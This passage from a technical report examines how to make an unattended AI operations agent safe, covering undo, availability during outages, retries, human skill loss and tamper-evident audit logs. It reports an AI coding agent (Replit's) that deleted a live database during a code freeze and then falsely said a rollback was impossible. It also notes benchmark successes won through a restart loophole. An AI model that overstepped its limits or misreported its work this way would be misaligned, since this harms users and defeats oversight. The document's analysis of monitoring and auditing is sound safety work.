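STRATUS is meant to allow only actions that it can undo. It blocks commands that delete a namespace, which is a group of resources, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

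The STRATUS paper tested the system with GPT-4o on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of failures in simulated cloud services, and on ITBench. It also tested versions that made only one attempt or that retried without undoing the previous attempt.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab repairs (13 problems) | ITBench repairs (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
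| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, the full version of the agent solved nine problems, while a version that couldn't undo its failed attempts solved three. The test is small, but the difference is plausible because failed repairs tend to leave the system in a worse state, which makes the next attempt harder.

Undo made no difference to the success rate on ITBench, where eight of the nine successes exploited the restart loophole mentioned earlier. Undo may still have been useful for removing side effects that the benchmark didn't measure.

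Retrying takes time. STRATUS spent an average of 13.5 minutes on each AIOpsLab problem, compared with 1.2 minutes when it was limited to one attempt. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. In production, customers would have to wait through each failed attempt. Current models are much better than GPT-4o and would probably need fewer attempts, but the shop should still limit retries.

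The permission to undo also has to last long enough. If the agent has permission to change checkout for ten minutes and discovers after twelve that its change made things worse, it can no longer reverse the change. The shop can avoid this by giving the gateway its own permission to restore the saved state.

### Evidence from production

Narya has much stronger production evidence than STRATUS, but it does a narrower job. It predicts which host machines are likely to fail and tries to protect customers' virtual machines running on them. It can stop placing new virtual machines on a host, move the existing ones elsewhere while they keep running, restart the host's operating system while preserving them, send the host for repair, or do nothing. Engineers decided in advance how Narya may combine these actions, because letting it try arbitrary combinations could have harmed customers.

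Microsoft compared the actions in controlled experiments on live machines. It also counted interruptions on the machines that received the moved workloads, so an action that only shifted the problem there wouldn't count as a success. Over fifteen months in production, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed procedure it replaced. Levy and colleagues estimate that always choosing the best of the tested actions would have reduced interruptions by 35%.

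About one in five of Narya's predictions of host failure was wrong. It could still be useful because moving a virtual machine off a healthy host usually causes only a brief pause. The same error rate would be unacceptable if Narya deleted the machine instead.

Microsoft still had to test its actions, even though the list was short and the actions were familiar. Engineers expected restarting the host's operating system to help with some disk-controller errors, and a few offline tests had gone well. But in production, all 51 attempts failed because the hosts didn't meet the conditions for a restart.

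Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a successor that builds on Narya and began operating in 2024. Microsoft credits it with a further reduction in reboots of more than 36%.

These results show that automatic repairs can help customers when the actions are narrow and their effects are measured. They provide much less evidence about whether a language model can choose well in an unfamiliar incident. Narya's service can compare actions statistically because it handles hundreds to thousands of requests a day. The shop has five bad releases a month, which is too few to learn which repair works best this way.

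Malik's network agents are closer to the shop's agent. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person and makes a needless repair in fewer than 5% of cases. Malik also reports that none of these needless repairs visibly affected customers, that there were no critical incidents, and that no action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

However, Malik gives the length of the deployment only as "multiple months" and doesn't say how many incidents the system handled, how many actions it took or how many it rolled back. The number of actions matters a great deal for a network serving millions of customers. By the formula used earlier for runs without a failure, zero critical incidents in 300 independent actions would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, and zero in 30,000 would lower that limit to about 0.01%.

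Staying within the predicted blast radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the predictions. A system that predicted that every repair might affect an entire data centre would rarely exceed its predictions, but it wouldn't limit the damage much. Malik's safety claims may well be true, but the paper doesn't give enough information to estimate how likely a serious mistake is.

### Detecting and repairing the agent's own mistakes

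Sometimes an agent itself causes an incident, and reversing its last command isn't enough to fix it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for such incidents after each step. A person writes rules in ordinary language, each naming the tool that triggers the check, the harm to look for, and the response. An agent that finds the harm contains it, restores a safe state and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

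One of their examples is an agent that copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The response is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. In the shop, a rule could check after every restart whether fewer than 14 healthy copies remain. If so, the agent would cancel further restarts to contain the problem, then try to recover the missing copies.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or use a web browser. The robot agent repaired 92.3% of incidents when it had written instructions for the response and 81.0% when it had to devise its own. For the browser agent, the rates were 97.7% and 76.6%.

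The new rules also prevented most repeat incidents. The researchers ran the same 100 risky coding tasks three times, and incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to zero. Nine rules were enough to do this, so each must have covered several tasks. But all the tasks were risky, so the result doesn't show how often the rules would block a harmless plan.

None of these agents repaired a production service, and AIR relies on the agent to judge whether it has caused harm. An operations agent that misreads a graph before a repair may misread the same graph afterwards. For the restart rule, the shop would do better to have ordinary software count the healthy copies.

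AIR also acts only after the step is complete. Its checks took about 7 to 12 seconds on average, and the responses took another 11 to 26 seconds. That is fast enough to stop a series of bad restarts, but a check after the step couldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion. In 18 of the 25 risk categories in the coding tests, including deleting files and posting sensitive ones online, the researchers marked repair as not applicable because the harm was irreversible.

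### What undo can't restore

Deleted data is the clearest example of something undo can't always restore. Undo can recreate an empty database with the right name and settings, but it can't recover the orders unless the shop has a separate copy. STRATUS moves files instead of deleting them, which helps as long as the agent can't also empty the backup volume.

Restoring a backup can lose data too. Suppose the agent damages the order database at 02:50 and the latest backup is from 02:30. If customers place ten orders a minute, restoring the backup removes about 200 orders. The shop may be able to rebuild some of them from the payment company's records, but somebody has to design and test that separate repair in advance.

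The agent also can't undo effects outside the system. If it emails 5,000 customers to say that their payments failed, restoring the shop's servers won't unsend the emails. If it retries payments and charges customers twice, the shop has to issue refunds. Chen and colleagues call this kind of corrective action "compensation". It can reduce the harm but doesn't restore the earlier state, so STRATUS's guarantee doesn't apply. The shop should require approval for actions with effects outside the system or leave them out of the catalogue.

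Rolling back a release is usually safer, but the old version may lack fixes that engineers have added since. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change). If engineers make 9 good changes after a faulty one before anyone notices the fault, going back to the last good version removes all 10. If AI tools help the shop's engineers make changes four times as fast, a rollback after the same delay could remove about 40 changes, one of which might close a security hole.

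The gateway can list the changes that a rollback would remove and page an engineer if any of them is a security fix. A feature flag is often better because it lets the agent turn off only the faulty part. But engineers have to build the flag before the incident, and the service has to work with that part turned off.

Google also wants AI to write and release a small fix for the fault, leaving the later changes in place. This keeps good work, but it releases code that nobody has used before instead of restoring a version that has already run in production. If a suitable flag exists, the shop's agent should probably try the flag first. If there is no flag and a rollback would remove a security fix, the agent should page an engineer.

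## Availability: working while other systems are failing

Permissions, limits and undo are only useful while the agent is running. The fault that stops customers from paying may also stop the agent, because checkout and the agent often depend on the same systems. The shop's agent can handle the checkout incident at 02:30 only if six things are working.

| Dependency | What the agent can't do without it |
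|---|---|
| Model service | Choose its next step |
| Telemetry | See the fault, or tell whether a repair worked |
| Login system | Get a credential for the rollback |
| Network | Reach the servers it has to repair |
| Ticket queue | Learn about the alert, or hand the incident to a person |
| Its own host | Run at all |

### Why 99.5% can still miss a tenth of incidents

If the first five dependencies are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five are available at once 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%. The agent needs all five to work, so it is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. If its host is also available 99.9% of the time, that rises to about 52 hours.

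If those absences were unrelated to the shop's incidents, the agent would miss about one incident in 200. With 60 incidents a year, that is about one every three years, which most shops could tolerate.

But if a tenth of the incidents also disable the agent, it misses six a year, 20 times as many. Those six are probably among the worst, since a fault that reaches the login system or the network usually affects more than checkout. If each lasts an hour and the agent never fails otherwise, its availability for the year is 99.93%, which looks better than 99.5% because the yearly figure mostly counts hours when nobody needed the agent. The shop should instead record whether the agent could work during each incident.

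### When repair tools fail with the system

During an outage in one Azure region on July 23, 2026, Microsoft's conventional automated recovery and rollback system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them. But the system relied on the same datacenter connectivity that the fault had disrupted, according to Microsoft's review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). The blog's author also suspects that the maintenance work that triggered the outage was missing from the event log because it never finished. If so, an agent searching that log for recent changes would have missed the trigger, as the engineers did.

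A Google Cloud outage on June 12, 2025 disabled several kinds of tool at once. Google couldn't publish its first incident report for about an hour because the outage had taken down its status page, according to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, and Google's report (in a copy posted by its customer Ventrata) says this left them with no signal of the incident. Grafana (2025), which sells monitoring software, warned that the outage might affect all its cloud products, including alerting, even for customers whose instances ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Engineers at the software company GitLab responded without their handbook, which was also down, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. An agent that read its runbooks from such a handbook would have lost access to them.

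An outage can also take down the login system an agent depends on. On October 20, 2025, a fault in one Amazon region spread worldwide because global services, including the one that checks identities and permissions, depended on that region. Some customers had trouble for more than 15 hours, according to Dubie's review of the year's outages in Network World. Short-lived credentials make an agent more vulnerable to this kind of outage. If an agent gets a new ten-minute credential for each repair, a thief can't use a stolen one for long, but the agent can't repair anything while the login system is down.

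Teams often don't know they have such a dependency. Discord's voice service failed on March 25, 2026 because of an undetected circular dependency, according to InfoQ's *Discord Reveals How a Hidden Circular Dependency Triggered Its March Voice Outage* (2026). Architecture diagrams may not show these loops, so the shop should cut off each of the six dependencies in a test environment and see what the agent can still do.

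### Claude investigating Claude's outages

Anthropic's reliability engineers face the problem unusually directly because they use Claude to investigate faults in Claude. In the March 2026 talk, Palcuie described turning to Claude before opening the monitoring dashboards, but answered "no" to the question of whether Claude fixes the incidents.

Claude does best at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve 2025, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds, it traced the errors to a bug in the image-processing code. It then pulled the failing requests and noticed that each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts that had all started sending them at about the same time and belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created from the same template. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Without Claude,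 Palcuie would have filed an ordinary bug and not called in the account-abuse team.

It is much weaker at identifying causes. Besides mistaking lost caches for capacity shortages, it tends to settle on one root cause when it drafts a postmortem, although most outages have several contributing factors. Anthropic's engineers now tell it to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure. Palcuie spoke before the release of the models that solve all of SREGym-Lite, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk.

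Better diagnosis doesn't remove the circular dependency. The New Year's Eve bug affected one type of request, so Claude could still answer others. In a complete outage, it couldn't have investigated anything. Palcuie's conference biography describes the job as having to fix Claude without Claude.

Amazon's Kiro team has a similar circular dependency. Its agent runs as a session of Kiro's command-line tool, and Somarouthu explains that the team's own service carries every request from that tool to the models. The agent could still work when a single model stalled at 2:33, but it would probably have stopped if the whole service had.

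### How often model services fail

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) is the largest collection of outage data. It records incidents at 30 technology providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The figures below count only disruptions that affected developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours.

| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838.2 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887.0 | 5.1 hours |

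Each total is more than 5% of the period. The companies' own figures are far better. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for the Claude API over the 90 days to August 26, up from the 99.17% it reported on June 10. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026.

These numbers measure different things. Wu counts the full length of a disruption even if it affected only one model or a fraction of requests. OpenAI averages over all models, customer tiers and error types, and warns that an individual customer's availability may differ. The availability for any one agent is somewhere in between and depends on which model it uses. The shop can measure this by sending its model a short test request every minute and counting the failures.

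Wu attributes 27% of disruptions with a stated cause to an upstream cloud provider, 20% to a deployment or configuration change, and 19% to overload. Vendors left out the cause in 95% of their reports, so these shares come from a small and possibly unusual minority. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), from Microsoft, similarly found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the company's language-model services. If the shop rents servers from the same cloud as its model provider, one fault could take down both checkout and the agent.

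A model service can also fail in ways that an uptime figure doesn't show. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic fixed one fault after 36 minutes, but a second kept many users from signing in or starting new coding sessions. Anthropic asked signed-in users not to sign out (*Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API*, 2026). An agent that opens a new session for each alert could have been locked out while older sessions kept working.

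On November 13, the Claude API and Anthropic's hosted agents ran poorly for about two and a half hours. Anthropic (2026) warned that scheduled tasks could start more than two hours late and that some had not run at all. Throughout that time, a separate fault at Microsoft also disrupted the tools that let Claude search customers' mail and calendars. An agent that needed those tools would have failed even if its model was working.

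### Hosting the agent somewhere else

A failure domain is a set of systems that one fault can take down together. The most direct way to keep the agent working during an outage is to run it outside the failure domain of the service it repairs, for example in another company's cloud. After its 2025 outage, Google promised to keep its monitoring and communications running even when Google Cloud is down.

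Moving the host achieves little unless the agent also has a copy of its runbooks, a source of telemetry, and a network route into production that doesn't pass through the failed systems. For telemetry, the shop could run a small program elsewhere that tries to buy something every minute. This would show whether customers can pay, but not what caused a fault.

The agent also needs a backup way to get credentials. Cloudflare found that only a few people could use its emergency access, and with limited tools, so it created backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. Every backup route also gives attackers another way in, so the shop should probably limit its own to reading telemetry and rolling back checkout, and alert an engineer whenever anyone uses it.

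### A second model provider

If the shop's only model service is available 99.46% of the time, the agent has no model for about 47 hours a year. If a second service were equally reliable and failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 15 minutes a year. But if 27% of the first service's outages started in a cloud that both providers use, the agent would have no model for about 13 hours a year.

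A single failure can disrupt several AI services at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists both ChatGPT and Claude among the services that a Cloudflare outage disrupted in November 2025. Kiro offers models from six developers, but Amazon hosts them all on one platform, so switching models would not help if that platform failed.

A second model also needs its own tests. The shop estimated p, the chance that the agent's action is right, using its usual model, and the backup's p may be much lower. Until the shop has tested the backup on the same incidents, the backup should investigate and page an engineer but not make repairs. Maintaining two sets of tests and prompts probably costs more than the second subscription.

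### Scripts that need no model

The simplest fallback is a script that doesn't use a language model. During a release, the script could compare servers running the new version with those still on the old one, and restore the old version if payments fail five times as often on the new one for three minutes. This would handle one of the shop's most common incidents even when every model service is down.

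Wu's registry offers some indirect evidence that such programs keep working during AI outages. Wu compared outages with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, apparently because they needed AI to write them. Programs already running carried on as usual, apparently without needing AI, and one common kind of trade occurred at 0.99 times its normal rate during outages.

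Anthropic keeps part of its own on-call system equally simple. It says that fixed rules raise the alerts for its build systems, and that incidents can reach an engineer through fixed rules as well as through Claude.

A script covers only the faults someone foresaw, and it can become outdated as the service changes. It also needs the same safety checks as the agent, so it must stop and page someone if telemetry is missing.

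### Resuming and retrying safely

An investigation can take many minutes, and the agent's program may crash or restart partway through. *Building AI SRE Agents, Part 2*, by the operations software vendor Komodor, recommends saving progress in a separate data store so that the agent can resume. The agent should save its findings after each step, not just when it escalates, because it can't write a handover after it has crashed.

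Saved findings go out of date quickly. Suppose the shop's agent decides at 02:41 to roll back checkout, then crashes and restarts at 03:10. By then, an engineer may have repaired the service another way. The agent can reuse its notes on earlier events, but it must check the current state again before it changes anything.

Retrying a write is riskier than retrying a read. Suppose checkout is running version 42, and the agent sends the gateway a request to roll back one version. The gateway installs version 41, but the network drops its reply. The agent can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it resends the request, and checkout ends up on version 40.

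The shop can prevent this by having the agent specify the intended result, such as "set checkout to version 41". Repeating that request has no further effect, a property that engineers call idempotence. But a delayed retry could arrive after an engineer has released a repaired version 43, and would replace it with version 41. The request therefore also needs a condition, such as "set checkout to version 41 only if it is running version 42".

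Some actions, such as restarting a server or refunding a payment, can't be requested by naming an end state. The harness can instead attach a unique number to each request. The gateway stores the number with the outcome, and if the same number arrives again, the gateway returns the stored outcome without repeating the action. But if the gateway crashes after issuing a refund and before recording it, a retry could pay the customer twice unless the payment company also checks the number.

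Retries can also prolong an outage by adding traffic to a recovering service. The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff, which Google promised to apply more widely after its 2025 outage. The program waits about one second after the first failure, then two, then four, with some random variation so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. Ten such waits add up to about 17 minutes, so an operations agent should give up and page a person well before then.

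### How long to wait before paging a person

Google's alert-enrichment agents have about two minutes to gather evidence before an engineer sees an alert. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that the agents query many sources in parallel and attach whatever they have found because any delay in mitigation is costly. In the shop's outage, at $100 a minute, a two-minute delay would cost $200.

An agent that makes repairs needs time to work, so the company has to decide whether to page an engineer immediately or give the agent a head start. Suppose an outage costs $100 a minute, and the agent fixes 70% of incidents within a five-minute head start. The other 30% last five minutes longer than with an immediate page, which adds $500 to each, or an average of $150 across all incidents, but engineers get 70% fewer pages. That may be a good trade for a minor fault, but if an outage costs $10,000 a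 minute, the company should page an engineer immediately and let the agent work in the meantime.

The alerting system, not the agent, should run a five-minute timer. When the timer expires, the alerting system pages an engineer unless it has confirmed that payments are working again. The page therefore goes out even if the agent has crashed, lost access to its model or never received the alert.

### Alert storms and spending caps

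A large outage can set off a hundred alerts at once. If the agent investigates each one separately, it can overwhelm the systems it queries and run up a large bill. Komodor considers such an agent worse than having none.

A cap on simultaneous investigations limits the load but creates a queue. If five can run at a time and each takes 13.6 minutes (the Kiro agent's median), a hundred investigations would take about four and a half hours, and the most important alert might be near the end of the queue.

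The shop therefore needs to reduce the number of alerts before they reach the agent. Alertmanager, a widely used alert router, can group alerts that share a label, such as the name of a service. It can also hold back alerts caused by a larger fault, so that "the network is down" suppresses "checkout can't reach its database". To catch repeats, the harness can give each alert a fingerprint based on its stable features and ignore new copies while an investigation is open. The remaining alerts go into a queue with the most serious incidents first.

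Grouping alerts can hide a second fault. If a bad release and a full disk both affect checkout, their alerts may arrive as one group, and the agent may stop after fixing the release. It should check that every alert in the group has cleared before it closes the incident.

Some duplicates will get through, and several sessions may investigate the same fault. Kiro's agents share a record of escalations that accepts a new entry only if none exists for that incident. If ten agents try to report the same fault to another team, the first succeeds and the other nine find the existing ticket.

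Komodor recommends a spending cap for each session and another for the whole system, so that a runaway agent can't use up tokens unnoticed. But the agent is most likely to reach the overall cap during an alert storm, and a cap that simply stops the agent would create another outage. The shop could reserve part of the budget for serious incidents and page an engineer when the rest runs out. With outages costing $100 a minute, a cap that saves $50 of model use loses money if it prolongs an outage by more than 30 seconds.

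### Noticing that the agent has gone silent

An agent that has stopped working looks much like one with nothing to do, so the agent sends a heartbeat signal to a separate monitor every minute. If three signals in a row fail to arrive, the monitor pages a person.

The heartbeat should test every step the agent needs to respond to an alert. Every few minutes, the shop sends the agent a test alert, and the agent has to call its model, read one metric, obtain a credential and complete a dry run of a rollback. A signal that shows only that the program is running can miss failures like the one on November 13, when a program could have been running normally while its scheduled tasks failed to start. The monitor and its paging service must sit outside the agent's failure domain, or the same outage may disable all three.

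This test will sometimes wake people unnecessarily. Anthropic had about fourteen disruptions a month in Wu's data, and the shop would have had no incident during many of them. The harness should first try the second model. If that fails too, the monitor can send alerts straight to the on-call engineer and wait until morning to report that the agent is down, as long as checkout is healthy and the alerting system still works. If alerting has failed as well, the monitor should wake someone immediately.

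### Can the person still do the job?

Nearly every fallback here ends with a page to an engineer, who may get less practice as the agent improves. Suppose four engineers share the shop's 60 incidents a year, or 15 each. If the agent takes over 90% of them, each engineer handles only one or two a year, and those are the incidents that were too hard for the agent or that disabled it.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to an operator. The operator's skills fade without practice, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine work. Bainbridge recommended regular practice on the real system or in a simulator.

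Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of Google's systems. They say engineers should instead set the limits within which agents act, check the data used to test them, and oversee their behaviour. This makes sense for routine repairs, where having engineers type rollback commands for practice would prolong outages. But Google's AI Operator still leaves the hardest incidents to a person, and writing good rules for an agent may not prepare that person to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

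Palcuie worries about this too and doesn't claim to have a solution. If Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback, the engineer who approves it may learn very little. Experienced responders are good largely because they have been through many outages, and agents now handle the easy ones that junior engineers used to learn from. Palcuie also points out that engineers who keep getting woken by the same fault have a strong reason to fix it permanently, and an agent that repairs it every night without waking them removes that reason.

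Some evidence suggests that AI help can leave people more capable. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. Those workers dealt with every customer themselves and could learn from the assistant's suggestions. An engineer who sleeps while an agent repairs checkout doesn't get that chance to learn, so the result may not apply to unattended operation.

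On April 7, 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff took part in a drill intended to build the "muscle memory" to use the company's emergency access routes under pressure. Cloudflare doesn't report whether the drill made anyone faster, but such a drill is a low-effort way to find a backup login that no longer works.

The shop could do something similar on a smaller scale. For one daytime shift a week, it could put the agent in shadow mode and have engineers handle the incidents, with the agent's findings hidden until they finish. These shifts would also improve the agent's tests, because the engineers would diagnose each incident without seeing the agent's answer. Some repairs would take longer, so the shop should exclude its busiest days and let the engineers call on the agent if an outage becomes serious. A few times a year, the engineers could also practise in a test environment without the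 model, the usual login system or the main dashboards.

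## Auditing: reconstructing what the agent did and why

When the shop's engineers arrive at nine, they find checkout running version 41 instead of version 42. The agent, a colleague or a conventional script may have rolled it back. An engineer watching a prototype would know which, but after an unattended night the engineers can only work it out from what software recorded at the time.

A poor record weakens most of the other safeguards. Engineers who can't see that the agent made a mistake won't suspend its permission, and if they don't know exactly what it changed, they may not be able to undo the change safely. Microsoft considers an agent guarded only if the company's platform can identify, for every consequential effect, who asked for it, what the agent did and touched, what data the action carried, what evidence supported it, and whose authority the agent used.

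Records also help engineers find repeated mistakes, such as the outdated line of documentation that ended up in several of the Kiro team's tickets. If every record lists the documents the agent relied on, one search finds all the affected tickets. For an agent with write access, the same search would find every repair that needs checking.

### The record of one action

Here is what the shop might record for a rollback. The measurements are illustrative.

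| Field | Entry for the checkout rollback |
|---|---|
| Request | Alert "checkout payments slow", 02:34; no human caller |
| Agent | The checkout agent's own identity; session number |
| Versions | Exact model version, prompt 31, runbook 12, harness 8 |
| Evidence | 02:38, payment metrics: median payment takes 6 seconds, against 0.4 before the release. 02:39, the same metrics by version: 20% of payments fail on version 42 and 1% on version 41. 02:39, release history: no change to how the shop stores orders |
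| Missing evidence | No database traces after 02:36 |
| Alternatives | Cache failure: unlikely, cache working normally at 02:39. Surge of customers: unlikely, usual number of orders |
| Permission | Roll back checkout only, valid from 02:40 to 02:50; the policy that allowed it |
| Action | 02:41, "set checkout to version 41 only if it is running version 42"; gateway confirms at 02:43 |
| Way back | Saved settings for version 42 |
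| Outcome check | 02:48, payments meet the SLO; 02:55, queues normal and all alerts clear |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. Zhao and colleagues recommend that each fact include a time range, a baseline, the source query and a link to the original data. They also recommend recording which software version produced the evidence, because log formats change between releases and a reviewer could mistake a new format for a change in the system's behaviour.

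The row for missing evidence shows a reviewer whether a search found nothing or the agent couldn't complete it. Without that row, the reviewer might take the lack of database errors in this record as evidence that the database was healthy.

The agent should write only the part of the audit record that covers the alternatives it considered and its reasons. The harness and the gateway can fill in the rest of the record from what they sent and received. The gateway should open the record before it makes a change and add the result afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, engineers can tell from the unfinished record that the change may have gone through.

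The record store can fail too. The shop won't want that to delay a rollback when an outage costs $100 a minute, so the gateway should have a second store. If it can't write to either, it should page an engineer, since a fault that disables both is probably more serious than a bad release.

### Actions, observations and explanations

An agent's log usually mixes three kinds of information that aren't equally reliable. Tool records come from the gateway, the credential proxy and the production system, and show what those programs did. Observations are the exact results that the harness passed to the model. Explanations are what the model wrote about its own reasoning.

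The harness has to save both the query and the output it passed to the agent, because what the agent sees can differ from the telemetry in the system. Suppose a query returns 10,000 log lines and the harness passes on only the first 200. A reviewer who reruns the query may find the decisive error on line 6,000 and blame the agent for ignoring it, although the agent never received that line.

Keeping the sources separate also helps engineers decide what to fix, because the agent's own summary might read much the same whatever went wrong. Suppose a rollback turns out to be a mistake. If the harness gave the agent an hour-old graph, the shop should repair its telemetry. If the graph was current and showed a cache failure, but the agent blamed the release, the agent's reasoning was at fault. If the agent asked to roll back checkout but the gateway rolled back a different service, the gateway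 has a bug.

Even an accurate tool record doesn't prove that a repair worked because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a successful reply from a tool doesn't show that the service recovered. The gateway's confirmation at 02:43 shows only that version 41 is running, so the record also needs a separate outcome check.

### Replit's agent explains itself

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nothing in production was supposed to change. When asked what had happened, the agent said that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway.

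The agent correctly reported that it had deleted production data, as Replit's chief executive confirmed. Its statement about the rollback was false, and if Lemkin had believed it, the data might have been lost for good. No log could confirm the agent's claim that it had panicked. People give reasons like this, and a model trained on human writing can produce them whether or not anything similar happened inside it.

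Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known about the recovery options. During an incident, engineers should query the database to find out whether a backup exists. They don't need to work out which explanation is right at that point.

Summaries by other AI systems need checking too. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the OECD's public incident database, describes the data loss as permanent in text that the OECD labels as AI-generated. Fortune, however, reported that Lemkin recovered the data.

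The reasoning an agent writes while working is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it can show which hypothesis the agent was testing when it made a query. But written reasoning is an incomplete account of what a model computes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

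The shop should treat the agent's explanations as claims to check. If the agent wrote that it ruled out a cache failure because the cache was working normally, a reviewer can look in the observations for a query about the cache. If there isn't one, the agent had no current evidence for that claim.

### Protecting the record

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call for a "complete, immutable record" of every agent's actions but don't describe how Google makes it immutable. The first step is to keep the record out of the agent's reach. The harness and the gateway send entries to a store under a separate account, and the store accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones.

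The store can make tampering visible by linking the entries in a chain. For each record rₙ, it computes a digest dₙ from the record and the previous digest:

dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁, rₙ)

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if its input changes at all. If someone alters record 5, its digest and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log store could recompute the chain, so the shop should send the latest digest to another company every few minutes. The intruder then can't alter any record older than the last copy without creating a mismatch.

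A chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. To find unrecorded actions, the shop can compare the production system's own list of changes with the action records every night. A change without a matching record means that someone or something bypassed the gateway.

### Secrets and personal data in the logs

A complete record can also end up containing secrets. During one investigation, Microsoft's agent found a customer's credential in a code repository. The agent repeated the credential in its report and saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it. No procedure for replacing credentials covered either copy. A log of everything the agent read would have contained another copy.

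Microsoft is testing software that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them, which keeps them out of anything the model writes. The software can remove only secrets it recognizes, so some will get through. The shop should save the cleaned results in its records and replace each secret with a consistent label, such as "credential A", so that reviewers can tell when the same secret appears twice.

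The rule against deletion is a problem for personal data. A query about failed payments may return customers' names and addresses, which the shop may later have to erase. The shop can keep that data in a separate encrypted store and put only a digest in the chain, so that deleting the data leaves the chain intact.

A plain digest of a phone number isn't safe, though, because someone could compute the digest of every possible number and look for a match. The shop should add a random value to each entry before computing the digest, store the value with the data, and delete both together.

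### How long to keep records

The evidence often disappears before anyone needs it. If the shop deletes detailed metrics after 30 days, a link to them will be useless in a review six weeks later. The action record should therefore include copies of the results the agent used, which are tiny compared with the full telemetry.

Some mistakes take months to surface. A rollback might remove a security fix without anyone noticing until an attacker exploits the vulnerability four months later. The shop could keep action records for two years, full transcripts of ordinary investigations for six months, and customers' data for only as long as a review is likely to need it.

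### Replaying a decision

Engineers can often reproduce a bug in ordinary software by giving the program the same input. A language model may respond differently to the same input, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, helps only if everything else stays the same. A model provider may change its hardware or software without changing the model's name.

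Zhao and colleagues recommend recording the versions, prompts, tool definitions, permissions and seeds, a snapshot of the knowledge the agent could consult, and every step it took. With these records, a team can replay the original investigation without calling the model. The replay shows what the agent did, but not whether it would do it again.

To find out why the agent made a decision, engineers can give the model the stored observations up to that moment and run it many times, with write actions blocked. Suppose the agent mistakenly rolled back checkout during a cache failure, and it chooses the same rollback in 18 of 20 reruns. The engineers then remove an out-of-date line from the runbook, and the number falls to 3. This is good evidence that the line contributed to the mistake, and much better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

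A mistake that occurs 5% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 20 reruns. During a rerun, the model may also request a query that the agent didn't make in the original investigation, so there is no stored result to return. Once the provider retires the model, the shop can only play back the record.

### Who reads the records

At the Kiro team's rate of about 250 unattended investigations a month, checking each one for 15 minutes would take more than 60 hours. The shop's agent makes only about five rollbacks a month, so engineers can read the record of every write action and sample the other records.

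Ordinary software should check all the records first. It can flag write actions without a valid permission, evidence that was out of date when the agent acted, and missing outcome checks. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for claims that have no source or conflict with observed facts. They also treat very short review times as a sign of automation bias, so the shop should record how long engineers spend on approvals and whether they open the evidence.

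A language model can then review the reasoning. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a case in which Google's AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident and failed to mitigate it. A second model critiqued its logic and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. They don't report how often such critiques are right, and a reviewing model may share the agent's blind spots.

People therefore need to read some of the records that automatic checks don't flag. Suppose the checks flag 20 of 250 investigations. Engineers read those 20 and a random 46 of the other 230, and in the random sample they find two mistakes that the checks missed. Because the sample covers a fifth of the unflagged records, those records probably contain about ten mistakes in total, although a sample this small can't rule out thirty.

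After a serious incident, engineers should read the whole record. Zhao and colleagues warn that an expert may still accept the agent's recommendation because the cited records look familiar, even though the agent never collected the evidence against it. One reviewer should therefore investigate the incident before reading the agent's conclusion.

### What EU law requires

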